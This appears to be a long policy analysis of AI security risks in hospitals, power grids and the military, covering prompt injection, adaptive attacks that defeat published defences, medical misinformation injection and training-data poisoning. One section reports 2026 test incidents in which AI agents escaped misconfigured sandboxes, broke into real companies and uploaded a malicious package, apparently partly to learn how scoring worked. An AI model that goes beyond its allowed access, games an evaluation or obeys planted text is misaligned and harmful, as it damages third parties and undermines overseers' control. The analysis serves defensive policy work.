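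### Why programmers could fix SQL injection

The standard fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the database a command with a blank in it. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank with what the user typed. This works against every possible input, and a programmer can confirm that the protection is there by reading the code.

An LLM has no separate place for data, so it receives data and instructions in the same stream of text. A developer can put tags around a patient's letter and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the tags and that instruction are also just text in the stream. Training makes the model likely to follow the instruction, but nothing guarantees that it will.

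In a December 2025 analysis for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do something for them that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with an LLM they can only make the trick less likely or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he thinks it may not be a good use for an LLM.

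His argument is strong, but it isn't a proof. Somebody may design a model that handles instructions and data separately, or train one that fails too rarely to matter. Even then, the fix could take years to reach hospitals. Programmers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, yet attacks peaked around 2010, because many websites had come to depend on databases before their owners dealt with the problem.

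### How often attacks on current models succeed

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells AI agents and has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

The same article also reports a much better result. Attackers failed in all 129 scenarios in which Anthropic tested its Opus 5 model as an agent using a web browser. This is real progress, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

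The security firm Gray Swan runs a broader test, which measures how often an attacker gets a model to follow planted instructions within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results from July:

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
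| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison, which makes the company look good. If the figures are roughly right, a hospital could cut its risk by a factor of ten by choosing a different model. The figures also suggest that newer models aren't automatically safer, since OpenAI's rate hardly changed from one version to the next.

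Attackers given a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. One clinic might accept that risk, but if an attacker wrote to a thousand clinics and each letter had an independent 0.2% chance of working, about two would work. The results would probably be more uneven in practice, because a letter that works at one clinic has a good chance of working at others that use the same model.

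Attackers also succeed more often when they can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within a hundred attempts about 99% of the time. The lower observed rate of 63% suggests that some of the test tasks were much harder to attack than others.

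Results vary even more with the job the model does. VentureBeat reports that attackers failed in all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With Anthropic's additional safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was still 57.1%. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The later model wasn't necessarily weaker, since the two tests may have used different attacks. A hospital would therefore learn little from a vendor's best published figure unless the test resembled the hospital's own use.

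### What happens when attackers study the defence

Many published defences seemed very effective until someone attacked them seriously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence. It used programs that repeatedly generated texts, scored how well they worked and revised the most promising ones. The team also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

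Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time against attacks adapted to them. Two of the defences make the user's real request stand out from the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Of four filters that try to detect malicious text, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

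Attackers are more likely to beat a defence called MELON if they know how it works. MELON runs the model twice, the second time without the user's request. If the model tries to take the same action both times, the request can't have caused it, so the software assumes that text planted by an attacker did. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know about this check and 95% of the time when they knew how it worked.

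Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, when they attacked filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal who writes to a clinic normally sees neither the assistant's draft nor any score. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a clinic that logs failed actions might notice them in time. But a determined attacker could buy the same product and practise on that copy, and the clinic would have no log of those attempts.

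These results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is very weak evidence of safety. The newest models might not fail as often, since the team tested defences from 2025 and earlier.

### Experiments on medical models

The small commercial models that Lee and colleagues attacked in 2025 gave unsafe advice in nearly every conversation. After the first bad recommendation, the simulated patient asked whether the treatment was safe. In 75 of 108 conversations, the models still gave the manipulated recommendation at the end, so checking with the chatbot would have done little for most of these patients.

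Newer models have the same problem in a subtler form. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, June 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It added one false sentence to multiple-choice medical questions, which supported a wrong answer but gave the model no instruction. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models switched to a wrong answer on about half of the questions they had first got right, most often (69.5%) when the false claim seemed to come from an authority such as a clinical guideline.

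Medical knowledge did little to protect the models from false statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the best score on the original questions, 83.5%, but fell to 29.9% when the false sentence was added. GPT-5.4 started at a similar level but abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers, compared with 65.0% for Gemini. Average accuracy returned to 70.5% when the models also saw a true statement supporting the right answer, even though they saw a false statement supporting every wrong answer too.

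The benchmark probably overstates the failures somewhat. A panel of clinicians, students and researchers reviewed a sample of questions and judged that the original answer was still correct after the addition in only 84.3% of them. In some of the others, a model may have had good reason to change its answer. A forged guideline might also mislead a doctor, not only a model.

These rates look far worse than the 2% for Opus 5, partly because the tests measure different failures. Gray Swan's attackers try to make a model follow planted instructions, whereas the medical researchers check whether a false claim changes the model's answer. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in a patient's letter, but not to ignore the letter's medical content, which the clinic bought the model to read.

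Counting successful attacks can also hide how serious they are. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) rated the clinical harm in answers from 13 models on a scale from 0 to 4, and found that a defence that reduces the number of harmful answers doesn't always reduce the number of severely harmful ones. A hospital that tested only with poisoned documents could underestimate its risk. In tests of medical agents, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that malicious instructions in the user's own request generally worked better than instructions in material the agent came across.

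### A defence that checks the evidence

Some medical systems use a team of LLM agents that discuss a case before deciding, but this does not reliably protect against planted text. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested this by adding one planted passage to each of 591 cases from medical exams. MDAgents, a team system built on the open-weight model Llama 3.3, switched from the right answer to the attacker's choice in 60.9% of cases, compared with 52.2% for the same model working alone. With another open-weight model, Qwen3.8, the team was slightly safer than the single model. A team can outvote one agent that makes a mistake, but here all the agents had read the same planted passage.

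The researchers then took the cases where a system had followed the planted passage, showed the passage separately to the same model, and asked only whether the patient's findings supported it. The models rejected the passage 84% to 89% of the time.

Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result. In one case, a planted note citing "expert consensus" leads the system to recommend reassurance for a newborn exposed to HIV, who needs a preventive drug. The defence separates the patient's record into findings, such as test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the system's decision, a model checks every judgment against the findings alone, so the planted note can't serve as evidence for itself. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again, this time recommending the drug.

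With the defence in place, accuracy on clean records hardly changed and attacks succeeded in only 4% to 7% of cases, compared with 10% to 24% with the best existing defence. Meta SecAlign cut MDAgents' accuracy on clean records from 81.4% to 61.9% and still let through more than half of the attacks.

The new defence was less effective against attackers who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times. They succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without it. The defence also doesn't protect against attackers who change a finding, such as a laboratory value, because it assumes the findings are correct.

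The checks cost only about $2 per 1,000 records. The bigger drawback is that the defence discards some good advice. When the researchers added a true note supporting the correct answer, the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen rose from 89% to 98%, but with the defence it reached only 93%. On the hardest set of questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it. The checking model discards any note it can't confirm, so it tends to reject a specialist's opinion when the system most needs one.

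None of these medical experiments involved an attack on a working hospital system. Real records are longer and messier than exam questions, and a doctor would normally see the advice before acting on it. The experiments show that planted text can change what a model recommends, but not how often this would harm a patient.

### Altered images and poisoned training data

Researchers have tried to defend AI models against adversarial examples for more than a decade. Nasr and colleagues describe a long series of defences that appeared at leading conferences and were then broken by variants of simple, known attacks. An image-reading model learns from examples a boundary between, say, benign and malignant scans. Every pixel in a scan can be changed independently, and training the model on one altered scan corrects the boundary only for scans close to it.

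The most successful method is to train the model on attacks. At each step, a program searches for the small change to the input that most increases the model's error, and the developer trains the model to answer correctly anyway. This protects the model, but only against the kinds of change the program searched for.

Hospitals can also protect the image instead of the model. If the scanner adds a digital signature to each scan and the diagnostic software rejects any file whose signature doesn't match, an attacker on the hospital network can't substitute an altered scan. The model would still be as easy to fool, but the attacker would have to get into the scanner or the signing system first.

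Energy forecasting could use a similar approach. A conventional model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand takes numbers as input, such as temperatures and recent consumption, so a hidden sentence can't affect it. An attacker would have to falsify the numbers. The utility can compare its weather data with a second supplier's and reject forecasts far outside the normal range, although small, consistent changes might pass both checks. The harm would then depend on how much spare generating capacity the utility had and how soon its staff noticed that demand didn't match the forecast. Experiments on models that read medical text can't show how large that risk is.

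Data poisoning is cheap. For their 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for $5, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Adding them to the training data raised the model's harmful output by 4.8%. An attacker wouldn't need access to the model, because developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where the attacker could publish the articles.

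A developer can reduce this risk by training only on trusted sources, but large models learn from far more text than people could check. Developers can instead catch bad answers as the model produces them. Alber's team compared the model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this filter caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful, so about one alarm in five was false.

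The filter does not remove the poisoning from the model. A hospital that discovered the poisoning could return to an earlier version, but only if it knew which version was clean. Nasr and colleagues also report that other researchers have repeatedly broken defences against poisoning and methods for making a model unlearn something.

### Designs that contain a fooled model

David C recommends relying mainly on ordinary code to limit what a system can do. He cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES for the same purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. FIDES uses information flow control, tracking where data came from and restricting what it can influence.

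In a clinic, software outside the model could label a stranger's letter as untrusted and give the same label to anything the model writes after reading it. If the assistant then tries to open an order form, ordinary code checks the label and blocks the action. The attacker's wording makes no difference because the code never interprets it. Like a parameterised database query, this protection works against inputs nobody has thought of, and an engineer can check it by reading the code.

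A more flexible design divides the work between two models. One sees only the doctor's request and plans the steps. The other reads the letter but has no tools and can return only certain items in a fixed format, such as a date or a drug name, so nothing in the letter can add a step to the plan.

Both designs make the assistant less useful, because a letter sometimes should change what the assistant does next. If a patient writes that her new tablets have given her a rash, a good assistant would look up alternatives, but a plan made before anyone read the letter may not include that step. The clinic could let the assistant ask a doctor whenever it needs to change the plan. That would restore some usefulness, but if the assistant asked too often, doctors might approve the changes without reading them.

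These designs also do not prevent false content. The model that reads the letter can still return the wrong drug or write a misleading summary, and the code will pass it on in the correct format. Blocking unauthorised actions removes much of the danger from a tool that sends commands to a pump or a substation, but far less from one that gives diagnostic advice, because the advice itself can harm the patient.

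### What would count as a fix

A fix would have to withstand attackers who know exactly how it works and have time to adapt. Testing cannot fully establish this because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, it can only show that particular attempts to break a defence failed. Cryptographers face the same difficulty, but breaking their best systems would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of rented processors does not offer comparable security.

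A regulator could still ask for much better evidence than vendors usually provide. Independent testers would get the full design of the defence, a large budget and several months. They would use skilled people as well as programs, because human attackers broke every scenario they tried in the 2025 competition, while the automated search broke 69% of a selected subset. The testers would attack the product as hospitals use it, count severe harms separately from minor ones, and measure how much useful work the defence prevents. If attackers still almost always failed, the regulator would have good grounds to lift a restriction for that use, but it would need to repeat the tests when the model changed.

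If a tool is dangerous because of the actions it can take, a restriction on it could end sooner, once an inspector had confirmed that ordinary code blocks the harmful actions. No such check exists for tools that give medical advice based on outside text. The defence by Sakib and colleagues is among the most promising, and attackers who kept rewriting their text still beat it about three times in ten. If lawmakers kept these tools out of hospitals until somebody fixed this weakness, they couldn't say when the restriction would end.

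## Would keeping AI out make hospitals and grids safer?

Keeping an AI tool out of a hospital prevents attacks through that tool. But patients also lose any benefit the tool would have brought, and the hospital's other computers remain as easy to break into as before. A restriction could therefore leave patients worse off even if the weakness it guards against is real.

Researchers have measured the benefits of some tools and the harm from some attacks fairly well. They know much less about how often attackers get in through an operator's own AI, and the case for a restriction depends heavily on that.

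### Benefits in breast screening and wind power

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported screening, in which a model first gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

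Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper.

| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
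| Share of all cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using the AI also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. At these rates, a programme that screens 50,000 women a year would find about 70 more cancers with the AI. Hospitals that kept the AI out because someone might tamper with a scan would lose this large benefit.

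The result for cancers that appeared between screenings is less certain. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, but the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it did. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would have been stronger evidence that the extra ones found at screening were dangerous.

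MASAI tested one use of AI, in which radiologists still looked at every image, and nobody tried to fool the model. It is strong evidence for that use, but it isn't evidence for or against using an LLM to draft medication orders. A ban on all AI with known weaknesses would still stop both uses, because image-reading models are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The trial also suggests what hospitals might lose by limiting AI. An attacker who lowered a scan's risk score could prevent the second radiologist from reading it, but not the first. To avoid this, a hospital could have two radiologists read every mammogram and use the model only to mark suspicious areas. It would probably still detect some of the extra cancers but lose most of the time saved on reading. The researchers tested the two uses together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

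Evidence from energy is harder to interpret. In 2019, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that a model that forecast wind output 36 hours ahead had raised the value of power from 700 megawatts of Google's wind capacity by roughly 20%. The companies compared this with selling the power without promising deliveries in advance, so the figure doesn't show how much better the model was than an ordinary weather-based forecast. A ban on the model might therefore reduce that value by far less than 20%. Supporters of limits by function would normally allow this use anyway.

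### What attacks have cost

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays a ransom. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a database of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

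In an earlier version of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found 74 attacks, which affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. In one comparison, they compared patients at attacked hospitals with patients at hospitals whose attacks came more than five weeks later. Criminals hit larger, urban hospitals more often, but nothing the researchers could observe predicted when an attack would come, so hospitals attacked later make a good comparison group.

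In that version, the comparison gave an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 80 patients in hospital at the time. A comparison with hospitals elsewhere in the same state gave a smaller and less certain increase of 0.77 points. The researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died during an attack might have died soon afterwards anyway.

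Banning AI from hospitals would almost certainly not have saved these patients. The attacks ended in 2021, before hospitals had LLM assistants, and McGlave and colleagues write that ransomware groups typically get in through deceptive emails or known flaws in widely used software. The study is still useful for judging AI tools, because it shows what can happen if an attacker, by any route, stops a hospital's computers from working.

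The best-known energy case is the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. In May 2021 criminals got into its office network with a stolen password for an old remote-access account. The company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The US government later recovered roughly half of it. The ransom was a minor part of the damage, which also included fuel shortages and the company's lost business. AI played no part here either, and a second login check on that one account would probably have stopped the attack.

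### Attacks through the victim's own AI

Restricting operators' AI can prevent only attacks made through that AI. Such attacks have happened in other industries. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens (digital keys that let one program use another) from Drift, an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites. They used the tokens to copy customer data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. A company that didn't use Drift would have been safe from this attack.

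But the attackers stole Drift's keys without having to fool its model. They could have done the same to any program with the same access. The attacker who tampered with Amazon's coding assistant a month earlier didn't exploit a weakness in a model either. Both cases support strict limits on what an AI tool can access, but they are poor evidence about how often criminals use prompt injection. Neither involved a hospital's medication orders or a power grid's controls.

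A lack of known attacks on AI tools in hospitals would not prove much. Tools that can act on patient records are new, and an attack on one might look like an ordinary mistake. If a sentence planted by an attacker made an AI assistant draft a doubled dose and a doctor signed it, an investigator would probably blame the doctor. To find the real cause, the hospital would need a record of everything the assistant had read before it wrote the draft.

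A blackout or the shutdown of a whole hospital would be harder to miss. If no one had traced one to the operator's own AI, that would be reasonable evidence that attackers aren't yet causing them often through such AI. It would be weaker evidence about next year, because operators are still connecting AI to more equipment.

### AI agents that broke in from outside

In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations during tests that AI companies were running. In July, agents using OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) reports that the agents were apparently looking for the test's answers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program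 worked. It reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found three more incidents. In each one, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine as an exercise. The model was told it had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and did have access.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* describes what the models did:

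- Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it broke into the website of a real company with the same name.
- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. In the hour or so before the package came down, 15 real systems ran it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the system had nothing to do with the exercise.

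Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Anthropic first treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It revised this view in a longer assessment, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers recreated the problem in a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. It is uncertain how well a simulation predicts the models' behaviour on the real internet. The original tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, and the company considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

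Restricting the victims' own use of AI would not have stopped these attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and connections that required no login. Banning AI tools at the victim companies would not have fixed those weaknesses. A law about which AI a hospital may use also puts no duty on a developer that tests an agent on its own computers. The companies running the tests could have prevented the break-ins by isolating the test environments properly, and some victims could have prevented them with better ordinary security.

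One victim's case does support a narrower limit. A security company automatically installed new Python packages to check them for malware. When it ran the package from Mythos 5, the package stole credentials from the checking system, and the model used them to get into a database. A machine that runs strangers' software, whether or not it uses AI, shouldn't hold credentials to anything valuable, for the same reason that an assistant that reads strangers' letters shouldn't be able to order drugs.

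Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report hadn't noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic hadn't reached the third. Attacks can go unnoticed, which is another reason to be cautious about taking comfort from a short list of known ones.

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the incidents as near-misses. He points out that AI can find and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while operators take months to discover and recover from an attack. His company sells equipment and security to those operators, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. If he is right, utilities mostly need to fix ordinary flaws faster, and AI might help them.

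### AI that finds flaws for defenders

On 14 July 2026 the US government launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for. It collects reports of software flaws that AI finds, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by priority. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it. According to Mondaq, selected reports then go to VINCE, an older system at Carnegie Mellon University where people who find flaws work with the vendors who have to fix them.

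Officials promised that GOLD EAGLE would bring patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that the programme mainly coordinates the work and doesn't order companies to fix anything. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown, but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. To judge whether it makes hospitals safer, we would need to know how many installed a patch before an attacker used the flaw, which a count of the reports the programme receives wouldn't show.

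Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to a model that searches software for flaws, and Anthropic reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. The project then added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and health care (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*).

The model seems to be good at finding security flaws. Professional testers checked 97 of the most serious findings from an early version of a related scanner for open-source software, the free shared code that most other software depends on. All but one were genuine, though 11 duplicated earlier reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anthropic warns that the scanner's reports can exaggerate how serious a flaw is.

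AI finds possible security flaws faster than people can check and fix them. In six months, Anthropic's models flagged more than 29,000 possible flaws in widely used software, but staff had checked only about 6,000 of them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Someone must then write a patch for each real flaw, and each hospital or utility must install it. Anthropic (2026) says "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

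Anthropic announced a further effort, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, on 8 October 2026. It will provide models, engineers and research to companies that protect or equip infrastructure operators, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. The programme is starting with a small group to learn which methods work, so it had no results of its own at launch. Anthropic itself acknowledges that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026).

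Old equipment is one of those ways. Simonovich expects many vendors to stop supporting older products and concentrate on newer ones, which would leave utilities with more known flaws that nobody will patch. Small utilities also lack staff. Anthropic offers smaller local governments up to $100,000 in credits for its AI services, and sometimes more for those that run power, water or transit, as SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports. A water authority with one employee could use the credits to find its flaws, but that employee would still have to fix them.

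The evidence so far strengthens the case for exempting defensive tools from any ban, though it is mostly about finding flaws and much of it comes from the company that sells the models. A scanner can also work away from live systems. Open-source projects that sign up for Anthropic's scans provide an isolated test environment without internet access. Someone might hide instructions in the code to fool the model, but if the isolation holds, the most likely result is a wrong or missing report. Anthropic's incidents show that isolation sometimes fails, so somebody has to check it.

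### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose a utility is considering an AI tool that would save it and its customers $2 million a year. Each year, there is a 1% chance that an attacker exploits the tool's known weakness and causes $400 million in damage, including harm to the public. These numbers are invented.

The expected loss is 1% of $400 million, or $4 million a year. If the utility uses the tool freely, it gains $2 million and loses $4 million on average, so everyone together is $2 million a year worse off. With a ban, the gain and the loss are both zero.

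The utility could also limit what the tool may do. Suppose the limits reduce the benefit by 30% and the expected loss by 90%. The annual benefit would then be $1.4 million and the expected loss $0.4 million, a net gain of $1 million a year.

The result changes if many operators share the flaw. In the ransomware study, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that attacked hospitals couldn't treat, and deaths at the nearby hospitals didn't rise. If one attack shut every hospital in the area at once, none could take in the others' patients. Utilities that lend each other staff and spare parts would have the same problem. Suppose this triples the damage for each operator, to $1.2 billion.

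| Choice | Benefit per year | Expected loss per year | Net result | Net result if a shared flaw triples the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free use | $2m | $4m | −$2m | −$10m |
| Limits | $1.4m | $0.4m | +$1m | +$0.2m |
| Ban | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Limits are the best option in both cases, but in the second they beat a ban by only $0.2 million. A modest error in any of the numbers could make the ban the better option.

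The best policy depends most on the chance of an attack. If an attack would cause a $400 million loss, free use is best when the yearly chance is below about 0.17%, or one attack in 600 years. Limits are best from there up to 3.5%, or about one attack in 29 years, and a ban is best above that. If the loss triples, a ban becomes best above about 1.2%.

The limits must also work well enough to be better than a ban. They would have to remove 65% of a $400 million loss, or more than 88% of a $1.2 billion loss. If one utility in ten set up its limits wrongly, as happened with the isolation in Anthropic's tests, and got no protection from them, the average reduction would fall from 90% to 81%. Limits would still produce a gain of about $0.6 million in the ordinary case, but they would lose about $0.9 million if the flaw were shared. Inspection could therefore determine whether limits are better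 than a ban.

The utility might choose differently from the public. If it had to pay only $50 million of the $400 million, its expected loss from free use would be $0.5 million. It would gain $1.5 million a year from free use and $1.35 million with limits, so it would prefer free use, even though that would leave the public and the utility together $2 million worse off.

The figure of zero for a ban is also a simplification, because it assumes that the utility carries on as before and that its existing methods have not become worse. If staff respond to the ban by using unapproved tools, the true figure is below zero.

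### The numbers nobody can estimate yet

Operators can measure some of these quantities. MASAI shows how to measure a benefit, and a similar trial could compare a tool with and without limits, which would replace the invented 30% with a measured figure. The ransomware study gives a rough idea of the harm when a hospital's computers fail, but not of the harm from a forged medication order or a misused pump.

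Nobody can yet give a good estimate of the chance that an attacker will exploit a particular tool in a given year. Developers measure how often an attack works when someone tries it. To turn that into a yearly risk, a hospital would also need to know how many attackers will try and how often a successful attack leads to harm.

A few years without an attack wouldn't prove that an AI tool is safe. If 100 hospitals used a tool for three years and none suffered an attack, the true chance of one could still be about 1% a year for each hospital. This calculation assumes that the hospitals would notice an attack and that their risks are independent. If they all use the same model, one new attack method could work against all of them in the fourth year, so their 300 combined years of use would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

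No one has a reliable figure for how much of the loss from attacks a set of limits would prevent, or for how much worse an attack becomes when it hits many operators at once. Engineers can test whether a one-way link blocks commands, but it is much harder to predict whether staff will still be checking the model's advice five years later. To predict the damage from a flaw that many operators share, they would have to estimate how many hospitals or utilities would fail on the same day and how much help would be left for each.

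## Military systems and the argument from competition

An army at war can be almost certain that someone will attack its AI tools, while a hospital can't say how likely an attack is. The army's enemy has money, skilled staff and a strong reason to try, since making a model overlook a tank may cost less than building another tank.

Armed forces also keep their test results secret. This makes an attacker's work harder, but probably not by much when a closely related model is sold publicly. As the attacks on MELON showed, attackers can often beat a defence without knowing how it works. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from finding and reporting weaknesses, so legislators often have to rely on the military's own account of how well a system works.

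Much of the law that covers hospitals and utilities doesn't apply to military systems. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exclusion. The laws of war still require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever software they use, but set no standard for how well a model must resist manipulation.

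If a hospital waits a year for a safer tool, its patients lose a year's benefit. A military that waits also has to consider whether a rival might attack in the meantime.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the version before 2023 didn't ban such weapons or use the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 version takes the same approach. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must approve it before development and again before anyone fields it.

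The directive's testing requirements address AI weaknesses fairly well. Developers must show that a weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must also protect it against tampering and retest it after significant changes. A weapon that stopped recognising vehicles when someone taped a printed pattern to them ought to fail these tests. But the directive sets no numerical pass mark, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

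It also covers only weapons, whereas much military AI gives advice. An LLM that ranks targets for an officer to approve could influence who dies without going through the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would close much of this gap.

The testing requirements above come from the January 2023 version of the directive, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed in March as the latest update. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required yearly reviews afterwards. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the revision as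 pending.

Pentagon officials approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems the doctrine discusses.

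The difference between approving and monitoring strikes matters a great deal if an enemy can fool the model. An officer who must approve each strike can prevent it by doing nothing, while an officer who only monitors has to notice the mistake and intervene in time.

### Rules on the security of military models

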